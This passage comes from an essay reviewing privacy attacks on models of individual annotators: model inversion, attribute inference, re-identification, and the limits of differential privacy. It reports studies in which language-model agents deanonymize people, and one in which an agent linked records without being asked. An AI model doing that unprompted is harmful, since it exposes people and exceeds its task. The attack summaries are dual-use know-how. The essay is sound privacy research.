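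Computer scientists have studied query attacks since *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced model inversion. The attack targets a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a drug against blood clots, from a patient's background and genes. The attacker knows the patient's background and actual dose, and wants to learn which version of a genetic marker the patient has. They run the model with each possible version and choose the one that best accounts for the dose, allowing for how common each version is. The guess was right up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% without the model. The attack also worked about 4% better on patients whose data had trained the model, so the model leaked something about those particular patients as well as a general link between genes and doses.

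The method could work on annotators too, since jury learning's model takes group membership as an input. Someone who knew a few of an annotator's real ratings could run the model with religion set to "important" and again with "not important", and see which setting reproduces the ratings better. This might not work well, because the annotator's own embedding may let the model reproduce the ratings under either setting.

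The following year, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked models trained on survey answers. The models were decision trees, which sort people through a series of questions. The paper compared attackers who could only query a tree with attackers who had a copy of it. Both already knew most of the target's other answers. One tree was trained on answers from 16,127 respondents to the General Social Survey, and the attacker tried to infer whether a respondent had reported watching a pornographic film in the past year. With queries alone, 38.8% of the people the attack flagged as viewers had said yes, about twice the rate in the whole sample. A copy of the tree also showed how many respondents had followed each branch, and with that information everyone the attack flagged had said yes.

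However, both versions missed nearly everyone who had said yes. The attack with the copy found only 0.7% of them, about 20 people out of roughly 3,000. On a smaller survey of 332 people, both versions found 21% of those who had admitted infidelity. All of the accusations made with the copy were again correct, compared with 86% of those made with queries. The attacks were far less reliable for people whose answers had not been used to train the tree.

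*Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) runs a comparable test on a current use of language models, writing answers tailored to one user. The attacker is the company that runs the model, and it has to pick the user's true attribute from a list of plausible alternatives. Unsurprisingly, it was right every time with the user's full profile. It was right 55% of the time with only the user's question, and 58.5% of the time with a method designed to limit what the company sees. The 3.5-point difference between the last two is seven answers out of 200, so it could be chance. The gap between the full profile and the other two conditions is more reliable, and it suggests that an attacker who can get the underlying record has little reason to use queries.

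### When the attacker has the embedding

An attacker who has someone's embedding doesn't need to guess which comments to ask the model about. *ML-Doctor* (2021) describes the usual attack, in which the attacker trains a classifier on the embeddings of people whose attributes are already known, then runs it on the target's embedding. To infer religion from an annotator model's embeddings, the attacker would train the classifier on annotators who stated their religion and apply it to those who did not.

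*Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) points out that an embedding of someone's data, such as the videos they have watched, is often much more informative than the raw data. This does not contradict the data processing inequality, because the model has also learned from everyone else's data which differences between people matter. The embedding describes where the person falls on each of these differences in a few numbers that a simple classifier can use.

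Kosinski and colleagues in effect carried out this attack on Likes. They first compressed each person's Likes into 100 numbers (30 for sexual orientation, where they had less data), using a standard technique that also underlies some recommender systems. They then used a simple formula to make predictions from these numbers. Annotator embeddings are probably harder to exploit. The volunteers had an average of 170 Likes each, compared with about 20 ratings per annotator in the toxicity collection. The volunteers also chose what to like, while annotators rate the comments they are assigned, and what people seek out probably reveals more about them than how they rate assigned comments.

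### What studies of annotators have found

Deng and colleagues looked for demographic patterns in representations of annotators, but their findings are easy to overstate. Besides the annotator embedding, their model has an *annotation embedding*, which is the average of the lists of numbers for all the labels a person has given. They plotted the annotation embeddings of 1,481 people who had labelled the sentiment of short texts, and the plot showed clusters. They divided the embeddings into five groups, and the typical age, politics, income and education differed from group to group.

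An average of this kind reflects how often someone uses each label, but not which texts they applied it to. It can reveal a habit of avoiding the extreme ends of the scale, for which Deng and colleagues found some evidence, but it can't show that a person objects to one particular sort of remark. Their method of finding each group's typical features also gives extra weight to rare ones. By this method, one group's most typical member was over 100 years old, nonbinary and without a high school diploma. A category with only a couple of people will look typical of a group if they happen to fall into that group. Deng and colleagues established only a difference between groups, because they did not try to predict any individual's attributes from the clusters.

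Orlikowski and colleagues instead tested whether annotators' demographics help predict their labels. They gave each of the 5,002 annotators a separate output layer, as Davani and colleagues had done, then added layers shared by all annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to these groups at random. For women's labels, the model scored 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 with random groups. They found no significant gain from the group layers for any of the four attributes.

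This does not mean that labels reveal nothing about these attributes. One reason is the ecological fallacy, named in Orlikowski and colleagues' title, which is the error of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Women and men can differ in their average ratings even if they overlap so much that knowing someone's gender barely helps to predict their next label. In a dataset of tweets about Brexit, three of the six annotators were Muslim immigrants to Britain and three were not. Deng and colleagues report that two of the three non-Muslims labelled the tweet "Islam has no place in Europe" as hate speech, but only one of the three Muslims did. Someone who guessed that the annotators who chose that label were Muslim and the others were not would have been wrong about four of the six.

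The other reason is that an attacker wants to know whether a person's labels help to predict an attribute, while Orlikowski and colleagues asked whether an attribute helps to predict a person's labels when the model has already learned from that person's other labels. If those labels revealed the person's sexual orientation perfectly, adding it to the model would bring no improvement, because the model could already have inferred it from the labels. Adding it would also bring no improvement if sexual orientation had nothing to do with the labels. The lack of a gain therefore can't settle how much labels reveal.

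Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, come closest to testing what an attacker would want to know. Using the same toxicity collection, they trained a model to predict annotators' demographics from their ratings and from a short survey. The survey asked, among other things, which forums people used, whether they had seen toxic content and whether they thought it was a problem. Predictions from the survey answers alone were the most accurate, with gender correct 63% of the time and race 47% of the time. Predictions of some other attributes were close to random.

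These results are modest. Women make up 49% of Orlikowski and colleagues' sample from the same collection, so always guessing "woman" would be right about half the time. For race, doing better than random is a weak test if one group is much larger than the others. Since the predictions relied on the survey answers, the results also don't show that toxicity ratings reveal anyone's demographics. They do give some support to the point about redundancy. With three of the four models that Jaggi and colleagues tried, adding people's true demographics to their ratings and survey answers reduced the error by only 0.01. With the strongest model, the error fell from 0.69 to 0.61, and demographics that the researchers had guessed from the other data lowered it to 0.66. Jaggi and colleagues warn that a seemingly innocuous survey may therefore reveal what annotators chose not to state.

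No published attack appears to recover real annotators' private attributes from an annotator embedding, or from queries to a model of their labels. A convincing test would train the model without demographic information, hide the attribute for some annotators, and then try to recover it from their labels, from the model's predictions and from their embeddings. The attack would also have to beat a guess made without the model, since *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) reports that attacks on other kinds of model often did worse than always guessing the most common value. The toxicity collection has the necessary labels and attributes, but its public version omits the annotator identifiers, and Deng and colleagues had to get the complete data from its creators.

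## Linking an anonymous record or model to a named person

Re-identification means linking an anonymous record or model to a named person. Attribute inference doesn't require this. For example, someone could infer from jokes about communion wafers that annotator 4127 is probably Catholic without knowing who the annotator is. Re-identification also differs from membership inference, which means learning whether a developer used a person's data to train a model.

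Suppose annotator 4127 is Maria. A colleague remembers her complaining about one bizarre comment, looks it up in the released dataset, and finds that only one annotator's rating matches what she said. The colleague has re-identified Maria without inferring any attribute, but cannot tell whether the developers trained the model on her ratings or held them out for testing. Someone else knows a dozen of Maria's ratings and notices that a toxicity model fits them far better than it fits new ratings. This suggests that the model was trained on Maria's data, but it doesn't reveal which ID number is hers or what she believes.

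### How a few fields single someone out

Record linkage means matching records from different sources that describe the same person. If only one source has names, the fields both sources share can be used to attach names to records in the other, even if no single field identifies anyone. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites an early calculation that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans.

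Annotator datasets seldom include dates of birth, but a pool of annotators is much smaller than a country. Orlikowski and colleagues modelled 5,002 annotators. Suppose that each field divides them evenly and independently of the others.

| Field added | Possible combinations | Average number of annotators in each |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 2 | 2,501 |
| Age (5 bands) | 10 | 500 |
| Education (5 levels) | 50 | 100 |
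| Politics (4 groups) | 200 | 25 |
| Parent or not | 400 | 13 |
| Importance of religion (4 levels) | 1,600 | 3 |
| Race (5 groups) | 8,000 | 0.6 |

With the first six fields, about 4% of annotators have a unique combination. Adding race raises this to just over half. Real groups differ in size, so people with common characteristics share their combination with more people than the table suggests, while someone from a small group may be unique after two or three fields. Krčo and colleagues give the example that among chief executives, a 30-year-old woman is easier to identify than a 50-year-old man.

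Maria's combination of seven characteristics is unique in the pool, but many Americans outside the pool may have the same combination. A stranger who finds it therefore can't be sure it is hers without knowing that she was an annotator. That knowledge reduces the candidates from the whole country to 5,002 people.

Labels narrow the search further, and the list of items someone labelled can reveal more than the labels themselves. In the jury learning data, five people rated each comment, so knowing one comment that Maria rated cuts 17,280 candidates to five. If those five rated the same batch of comments, knowing a second comment would not separate them, but their ratings probably would. If each of the others gave the same rating as Maria 40% of the time, independently for each comment, four of her ratings would single her out about 90% of the time.

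### Behaviour that identifies people

In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with ID numbers in place of names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) examined how much an attacker would have to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their program compares the few ratings and dates the attacker knows with every record, and gives more weight to films that few people rated. It reports a match only if the best record scores much higher than the second best.

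Eight ratings were enough to pick out 99% of the Netflix subscribers' records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings were enough for 68%, if the dates were accurate to within three days. These figures apply to an attacker who already knows part of a person's record, so they don't measure how many subscribers a stranger could name. To test that, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the records with the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film site, and found two strong matches. They could not confirm either match, but the stronger one scored 28 standard deviations above the next-best candidate. The matching Netflix record showed strong opinions on political and religious films that the user's public ratings did not reveal.

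Netflix subscribers were easier to identify if they had rated obscure films. Chess players can also be identified by their decisions, even though they all start from the same position. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues trained a network to turn each game into 512 numbers, so that games by the same player get similar numbers. The average over 100 games represents the player, much as an embedding represents an annotator. Given another 100 games by an unknown player, the program picks the candidate with the most similar average. Among 2,844 candidates, it was right 98% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used only moves from the fifteenth onwards, which excludes most memorised openings. It was equally accurate for players whose games were not used to train the network. Accuracy fell to 54% with 41,184 candidates. The researchers warn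 that the method could link accounts that a player wants to keep separate.

A model that predicts a person's behaviour can also be used to identify that person. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) describes models that each predict one player's moves, and reports that the models could be used to identify almost perfectly which of 400 players had played a sample of games. An attacker who knew some of Maria's ratings could similarly check which annotator's model predicts them best. The result would be much less certain, because each chess model learned from thousands of games and most annotators in the toxicity collection supplied far less data.

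*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* reports the closest test on annotators. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers in writing. A classifier given their labels and explanations identified the annotator 57.3% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time from groups of 50. Annotators therefore seem to have stable individual habits. But picking one person out of thousands is much harder than picking one out of four, and explanations reveal writing habits that toxicity ratings do not.

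### What language-model agents add

Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design an algorithm for one kind of data. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a similar task in plain English. The agents received the records of 1,000 Netflix subscribers and a few ratings from one of them, with some details altered. With eight ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 99.0% of the time, slightly more than the older method's 98.3%. With two, it succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the older method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. The attack also no longer needs a specialist, which is probably a larger change than the gain in accuracy.

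Agents may also link a person's records without being asked. In InferLink, a benchmark by Ko and colleagues, each case has two invented ten-record tables with exactly one person in common. When the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user asked for a match, the figures were 92% and 85%. An instruction to protect privacy cut all four figures to 7% or less, but when the user named a target, it also reduced Claude 4.5's score for completing the task from 0.99 to 0.45. Ten-record tables with a guaranteed match are far easier to link than real data, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed in practice.

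In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, by searching the open web. They gave the agent descriptions of the users with names and links removed. It correctly named 226 of them, at $1 to $4 per person, and 90% of the names it gave were right. All 338 had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from the forum, so they were probably less guarded than people who want to stay anonymous.

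Opinions alone were weaker clues. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets and used language models to match users across them, tuning the system so that 90% of its matches were correct. It correctly matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A large crowd also gives less protection than one might expect. In a separate test that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, raising the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000 reduced the share found only from 68.3% to 55.2%.

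Some digital twins rely on interviews, which contain richer clues. The AI company Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) had an agent search for publications that 24 of the scientists seemed to describe. It found the correct publications for six of them, taking about four minutes and costing less than $0.50 each. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Scientists are unusually easy to trace because they publish their work under their own names.

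An agent can also start with a known person and gather information about them. The one described in *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs little more than a name and an affiliation. Within ten minutes and for less than $3, it uses public sources to assemble a profile whose facts are over 90% correct. If the profile includes age, education or children, an attacker could compare it with an annotator's demographic fields. Most of these tests used models from 2025, so current agents may well do better.

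### Removing the clues, and what it costs

Krčo and colleagues tested 12 anonymization tools on invented texts. They counted a person as re-identified if a tool left in an address or other direct identifier, or if the remaining details matched fewer than five Americans. The risk of re-identification was 44% when the texts gave personal details in a standard form and 69% when the forms were unusual.

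In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) took 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an agent had already traced, anonymized them by several methods, and had three agents try to trace them again. Their method, AURA, uses web search to find which details could identify each interviewee, then rewrites only the risky passages and chooses the version that leaks least. They also tested a form of differential privacy that replaces words at random.

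| Method | Interviews still traceable, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a tool that removes names and similar identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Differential privacy, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |
| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

AURA's results are the best compromise in the table, but the method isn't guaranteed to protect against a future agent that finds clues current agents miss.

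A similar compromise is harder for labels. AURA can replace a rare job title with a general one and keep the opinion next to it, but an individualized prediction model has to learn the same pattern of labels that identifies the annotator. Netflix said it had altered its ratings to protect subscribers, but when Narayanan and Shmatikov checked the records of two acquaintances, at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed in one and 5 of 229 in the other. They argue that much larger changes would have made the data useless for the contest.

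### Whether ID numbers keep annotators anonymous

Researchers often treat annotators as anonymous because a dataset identifies them only by number. Deng and colleagues say this of all eight datasets in their benchmark. But one of the eight, the Brexit dataset, separates three Muslim immigrants from three other annotators, so each person can be mistaken for only two others. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgments about faces, replaces workers' platform IDs with random ones and describes the data as de-identified. With the annotators' consent, it also publishes each one's age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity.

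Sometimes a record's ID is enough to find the person's name. Amazon gave each worker on Mechanical Turk, its crowd-work platform, the same 14-character ID that it used for their activity as a customer. According to UT Austin News' *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (2013), a web search for the ID often turned up the worker's product reviews and wish lists, and in many cases a name and photograph. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) notes that researchers may publish these IDs without knowing the risk, and cites a paper that printed them in a figure.

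If an annotator's ID is random, an attacker who wants to link it to a named person needs information about that person that overlaps with the record, such as demographic details or a few known ratings. The attacker also needs either a reason to think the person took part or a match too distinctive to be a coincidence. A colleague, relative or employer might have both, but a stranger usually won't, because people seldom publish their ratings of assigned comments the way they publish film reviews. The platform that pays the annotators may not need to match records, since its payment records can connect an ID to a name. No published study appears to have identified a crowd worker by name from toxicity labels alone. A random ID is therefore reasonable protection against a stranger who has only the dataset, but it is unreliable against someone who knows the annotator.

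Dataset owners can't control what an attacker already knows, but they can release fewer details that an attacker could match to a person. If they kept only gender and three age bands, the 5,002 annotators would fall into groups averaging about 830 people. Merging rare categories protects people in groups much smaller than that average, and checking the smallest group shows whether anyone is still the only person in theirs. Krčo and colleagues cite five people as a common minimum group size.

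The check has to count people rather than records, however. *WELD* (2025), a dataset of emotions at work, leaves out names, gender, ethnicity and departments, and reports a smallest group of eight. But participant ID is one of the fields that define the groups, so the eight appear to be records of one person. Orlikowski and colleagues note that adding annotators improves privacy only if the system also combines the individual predictions effectively.

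Owners can also give each annotator a new random ID in every dataset. If IDs are reused, someone could combine a toxicity dataset that records an annotator's religion with a survey that records the same person's town and occupation, and the three details might single that person out. New IDs don't prevent matching by behaviour, and within one dataset an ID still links all of a person's labels. Removing IDs breaks that link only if nothing else in the data can replace them. In Fleisig and colleagues' data, most sets of answers were unique, so they could serve as IDs.

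## Whether predicting a fact about someone discloses it

Someone can learn a private fact about a person from that person's own labels, or by imputation, which uses only patterns in the population. People disagree about whether imputation invades privacy. One argument is that a prediction made by imputation is not a disclosure, because a study or model breaches a person's privacy only if it reveals information from data that person supplied. On this view, a prediction that would have been the same without that data is not a breach, even if it is accurate and unwelcome.

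Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist who helped introduce differential privacy, illustrates the argument with a smoker. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer that knows the man smokes raises his premiums. The study has harmed him, but its conclusion would have been the same if he had refused to take part. Dwork therefore does not count the harm as a breach of his privacy.

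The argument protects useful research, since findings are useful only if they apply to people outside the study. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans cite Frank McSherry, another inventor of differential privacy, who considers such inferences simply science. They also cite Graham Cormode, who argued that a model creates a privacy risk if it helps anyone infer someone's personal information more accurately, whether or not that person's data went into the model.

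### What the imputation test shows

Jayaraman and Evans designed a test to measure what an attacker learns from a model beyond what the attacker could have guessed without it. They trained a neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which surgical procedure a patient had. For 10,000 of these patients, the attacker knew the other details but not whether the patient was Hispanic. About 28% were, and the attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be. Some attackers could only infer this using a separate set of hospital records. Others could also query the network or had a copy of it.

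| Separate records the attacker had | Correct by imputation alone | With queries as well | With a copy as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

Attackers with 5,000 records gained almost nothing from the model. Queries seldom helped by more than the margin of error, and an attacker who used queries without imputation did no better than chance. Having a copy of the model helped a good deal when records were scarce, because the attacker could look for neurons that were more active for Hispanic patients. A copy helped even more in a similar test on census records, where 6% of people were Asian. With 500 records, imputation was correct for 25 of the 100 people it picked as Asian, while an attack on a copy of the model was correct for 82.

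To find out whose data was responsible, Jayaraman and Evans looked at patients whom imputation rated unlikely to be Hispanic but the copy strongly indicated were Hispanic. On average, 39 of them were. After the researchers removed those 39 from the training data and retrained the model, the attack still exposed about 23 of them. It also exposed about 11 patients it had missed before, so some of the drop from 39 to 23 was probably due to randomness in training. The model's information about most of the 39 must have come from other patients' records.

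The imputation test alone can't show whether a prediction is a disclosure in Dwork's sense. It compares an attacker who has the model with one who doesn't, whereas Dwork's standard compares a model trained on the person's data with one trained without it. An attacker can learn a lot about Texas patients in general from a model without learning anything that came from a particular patient's record.

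Later researchers have also used this test. *DeSIA* (2025) calls the problem "the imputation issue" and notes that recent work measures attacks both with and without the model. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) compares its attack on synthetic data with guesses learned from a separate dataset. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) shows how a baseline can change the conclusion. It describes an attack that reconstructed individual records from the US Census Bureau's published tables and linked them to people. Compared with a baseline that simply assigned people the majority race or ethnicity, the attack demonstrated no vulnerability.

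Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz give the most substantial reply in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025). Two of them had helped design one of the attacks that did badly in the test. They argue that the test gives the imputing attacker unrealistically good data. An outsider rarely has records that match the private training data both overall and within each occupation or ethnic group. They also argue that average results understate the risk to the most vulnerable people, since an attacker can use the model's confidence to find groups whose private attribute is easiest to predict.

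On one census dataset, their attack was right for 70.6% of all records, while imputation was right for 74.5% with well-matched data and 65.1% with mismatched data. For the most vulnerable tenth of the records, which the attackers chose by characteristics such as occupation and race, the attack was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 77.9% and 68.7% for imputation. Querying a model can therefore help a realistic attacker, which the original test had made doubtful. But a group was vulnerable because the private attribute was closely correlated with the model's output in that group. That correlation is still a pattern in the population, so the reply strengthens Cormode's objection more than it weakens Dwork's argument.

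### Whether a breach requires the person's own data

The smoker might accept that the study did not breach his privacy and still object to what the insurer did. Several theories of privacy would support him, though most technical research has addressed other privacy risks. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, classify attribute inference by language models as a privacy incident separate from the leaking of training data. They examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting chats from direct leaks. The other 8% covered attribute inference and two other kinds of incident.

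Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it belongs to. According to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), this judgement depends on the type of information, the social context, the recipient and the principle that governs the transmission. A doctor may pass a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. On this view, an employer who works out the diagnosis from shopping records does something similar to one who reads the medical file, because in both cases medical information has reached someone who should not have it.

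Nissenbaum's theory is hard to apply to new practices because they have no settled norms. Nobody has an established expectation about who may see a prediction of how a crowd worker would rate a joke, and if such predictions became common, people might come to expect them. Under the theory, the practice would then seem acceptable merely because it had spread. Nissenbaum responds by asking whether a new practice serves the purposes and values of its setting, but people may disagree about those too.

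Monteiro and colleagues provide some evidence of what people expect. They had a language model draw inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. Each participant rated about 12 inferences, half of which they had picked themselves. The system selected the other half as the most sensitive of the rest. Participants were mostly comfortable, with an average rating of 4.0 out of 5 across 215 inferences, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Average comfort was 1.7 for the 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, and 3.2 for those they found intrusive but unsurprising.

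Participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use an inference. Average comfort was 3.75 if the AI company used it to improve future conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Participants also minded inferences that ignored why they had typed something. One participant had brainstormed ideas for a course on acting for business, and the system inferred an interest in acting. An annotator who rates comments to help train a filter could make a similar complaint, because they are doing a task rather than describing themselves.

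These results fit contextual integrity fairly well, but they are weak evidence for it. The 18 participants were unusually familiar with AI, the questions paired each recipient with a different use, and no advertiser received anything. Every inference also came from the participant's own chats, so the study cannot show how people feel about imputation. Participants were uncomfortable with 15 inferences they considered accurate and 22 they considered inaccurate, which suggests that accuracy is not the only thing that matters to them.

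Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, argues that a company can violate someone's privacy without having that person's data in the training set. He defines a violation of predictive privacy as predicting personal information about someone without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The company can learn the pattern entirely from other people's data, such as the profiles of Facebook users who state their sexual orientation. When these users consent to the use of their data, they therefore also affect people who haven't consented. Mühlhoff concludes that society as a whole needs protection from companies that can make such predictions.

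Mühlhoff also uses the example of a smoker named Alice. A study can establish that smokers get cancer more often, but someone who treats Alice as a future cancer patient is guessing about one person. Mühlhoff calls this step from a group statistic to a prediction about an individual the "prediction gap". It means that a prediction can violate Alice's predictive privacy even if it is wrong.

This makes the concept very broad. Alice might lose a job because of a false prediction that she will fall ill, but the prediction reveals nothing about her, and her complaint sounds more like one of discrimination than of lost privacy. Mühlhoff accepts that bank advisers and recruiters made such guesses long before AI, but argues that companies gain a new kind of power now that they can make them about whole populations at almost no extra cost. That is a good reason to regulate predictions, but it doesn't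 explain why the wrong should be called a breach of privacy.

Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a more limited remedy in 2019, a *right to reasonable inferences*. It would apply to hard-to-verify inferences that are invasive or could damage a person's reputation. A company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is reliable. The person could then challenge the result. An insurer could probably justify predicting cancer from smoking, but would struggle to justify predicting it from taste in films.

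Mühlhoff objects that even a reasonable inference is a guess about an individual and can lead to unequal treatment. This objection is a little unfair, since the proposal covers whether an inference is acceptable for its purpose as well as whether it is reliable. However, the company would be the first to judge what is acceptable.

These objections are mainly to the people who make or use a prediction, whereas Dwork's argument defends the study that produced the general finding, so a reader can accept both. The distinction matters in practice because, as Jayaraman and Evans point out, people cannot prevent an inference from population patterns by withholding their own data. Only limits on what the model reveals, or on who can use it, would help them.

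### When the person's own labels are in the model

An objection to an individualized prediction model doesn't need a new theory of privacy, because its predictions about a person would be different without that person's data. In Dwork's example, the study supplies the link between smoking and cancer, but the insurer already knows that the man smokes. An individualized prediction model can supply both the general link and the information about the person, because it learns from everyone how labels relate to one another and also contains information about how this person labels. The attacker who became 81% confident of an annotator's private attribute also needed population rates, but the evidence specific to that annotator came from the annotator's own labels.

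One can measure how much a prediction depends on a person's data by making it again without that data. Suppose a model predicts Maria would rate a joke about communion wafers 3.6 out of 4 for toxicity, and a model given her demographics but not her labels predicts 1.9. By Dwork's standard, only the difference of 1.7 discloses anything from her labels. For a prompted twin, this test only requires deleting the person's interview or answers from the prompt. A trained model has to be retrained without the person's labels, which unlearning methods try to avoid.

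Researchers have in effect run this test on average accuracy. Personal data clearly improved the predictions of jury learning and of Park and colleagues' twins. It also changed the predictions of Peng and colleagues' twins, but hardly made them more accurate. The defence that a prediction would have been the same without the person's data therefore holds for only some individual predictions, and a user who sees only the output can't tell which.

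### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy turns Dwork's comparison into a mathematical limit. Suppose that a procedure *M*, such as training a model, uses some randomness, so that the same dataset can produce different outputs. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except for one person's data. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

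Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Here Pr means probability and e is about 2.718. ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0, the person's data has no effect on the output. If ε is 1, the person's data can make any output at most about 2.7 times as likely. The small number δ (delta) allows for rare failures, and the examples below assume it is 0.

How well annotators are protected depends heavily on what counts as one person's data. Many systems protect one record at a time, which here might mean one label. But Maria gave 20 labels, and the limits for each label multiply. With ε = 1 per label, all 20 together could make an output e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely, which is too loose a limit to be useful. To protect Maria rather than each of her labels, *D*′ has to replace everything she supplied, including her demographic details and survey answers.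 The developer then has to cap each annotator's influence on the model or add more noise, and both tend to reduce accuracy.

Suppose the guarantee does cover everything Maria supplied, with ε = 1. An attacker who knows everyone else's records thinks there is a 5% chance that she has a private attribute, or odds of 1 to 19. No output from the model can multiply those odds by more than 2.718, so the probability can rise to at most about 12.5%. Some versions of the definition cover only adding or removing a person, so replacing Maria's data counts as two changes and the limit rises to 28%.

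The attacker in this example has to know everyone else's records, because otherwise the attacker could also learn about the population from the model. Differential privacy deliberately allows that kind of learning. For example, someone who had never heard that smoking causes cancer could learn it from a differentially private study and become much more certain about a particular smoker's cancer risk.

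Jayaraman and Evans found the same thing when they retrained their models with ε = 1, protecting one record at a time. The attacks worked about as well as before. On the census data, an attacker with 500 records and a copy of the model picked 100 people as Asian and was still correct for 85 of them. In a comparison using 5,000 records, the attack was about equally accurate for people inside and outside the training data (88% and 89%). Taking part therefore made little difference to anyone's risk, which is what the method is meant to ensure. But the method did not reduce the risk itself, and it lowered the hospital model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%.

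Mühlhoff regards this as a reason for suspicion. In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, he calls differential privacy and predictive privacy "antagonists". He argues that a promise of strong anonymity makes people more willing to share sensitive data, which companies can use to train models that make predictions about everyone else. He does not measure how often this happens, but the hospital and census results show that one kind of protection can exist without the other.

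### Why it conflicts with individualized predictions

An individualized prediction model is useful only if its predictions depend on the modelled person's data, and differential privacy limits that dependence. Suppose a developer protects Maria with ε = 0.5 and counts the predictions about her as part of the protected output. Averaged over the randomness in training, the model gives a 30% chance that she would call a comment toxic. If all her labels had been different, that chance would have been between about 18% (0.3 × e^-0.5) and about 49% (0.3 × e^0.5).

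Even if two people had completely opposite opinions, the model could at best give one of them a 62% chance of calling the comment toxic and the other 38%. To give them 95% and 5%, it would need an ε of about 2.9 for that comment alone. The limit also applies to all the predictions about Maria combined, so a model that answers questions about hundreds of comments has to divide the same small ε among them. Jury Learning suggests differential privacy, which therefore works for the shared network, but also applying it to each juror's predictions would remove most of what makes them individual.

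Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, faced a similar problem. They wanted a service that collects private information from many people and recommends an action to each, such as a driving route. A good recommendation has to depend on where the driver is going, so it can't also hide the destination. They therefore introduced *joint differential privacy*, which leaves each person's own output out of the guarantee:

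Pr[*M*(*D*)₋ᵢ ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′)₋ᵢ ∈ *S*] + δ

The symbol ₋ᵢ means the outputs for everyone except person *i*, whose data differs between *D* and *D*′. Maria's route can depend on her destination as much as necessary, but the other drivers' routes can reveal very little about it. This holds even if all the other drivers pool what they know, as long as Maria keeps her own route private.

Joint differential privacy suits a film service that shows recommendations only to the customer they are about. It gives much less protection in jury learning, where a moderator sees the predictions about Maria and she may never see them. Other jurors' predictions would reveal little about her, but the guarantee doesn't cover the predictions about her. The same problem arises when a company consults a digital twin of its customer. The guarantee also leaves the operator of the service with everyone's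 original data.

Developers could also keep the personal part of the model on the person's device. In a system like jury learning, Maria's phone could store her 32-number embedding, and the server could hold only the shared network. The server would send a comment to the phone, which would return a predicted rating. Nobody could then steal all the annotators' embeddings from one place, and Maria could delete hers. But the shared network would still have learned from her labels unless the developer trained it with differential privacy. A prompted twin would also need a language model on the phone, or her interview would have to leave the phone whenever someone asked the twin a question.

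The predictions also leave the phone, and someone who collects enough of them can learn much of what the embedding contains. The phones could instead combine their predictions in encrypted form and reveal only the jury's average, with random noise added. On a scale from 0 to 4, replacing one of twelve jurors can change the average by up to a third of a point. To protect each juror with ε = 0.5, a standard method would add noise of about 0.67 points on average to a single verdict, slightly more than jury learning's typical error. With 1,200 jurors, the noise would be less than 0.01 points, but a moderator could no longer see what the system predicts for any one of them.

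## When labels, predictions and models count as personal data

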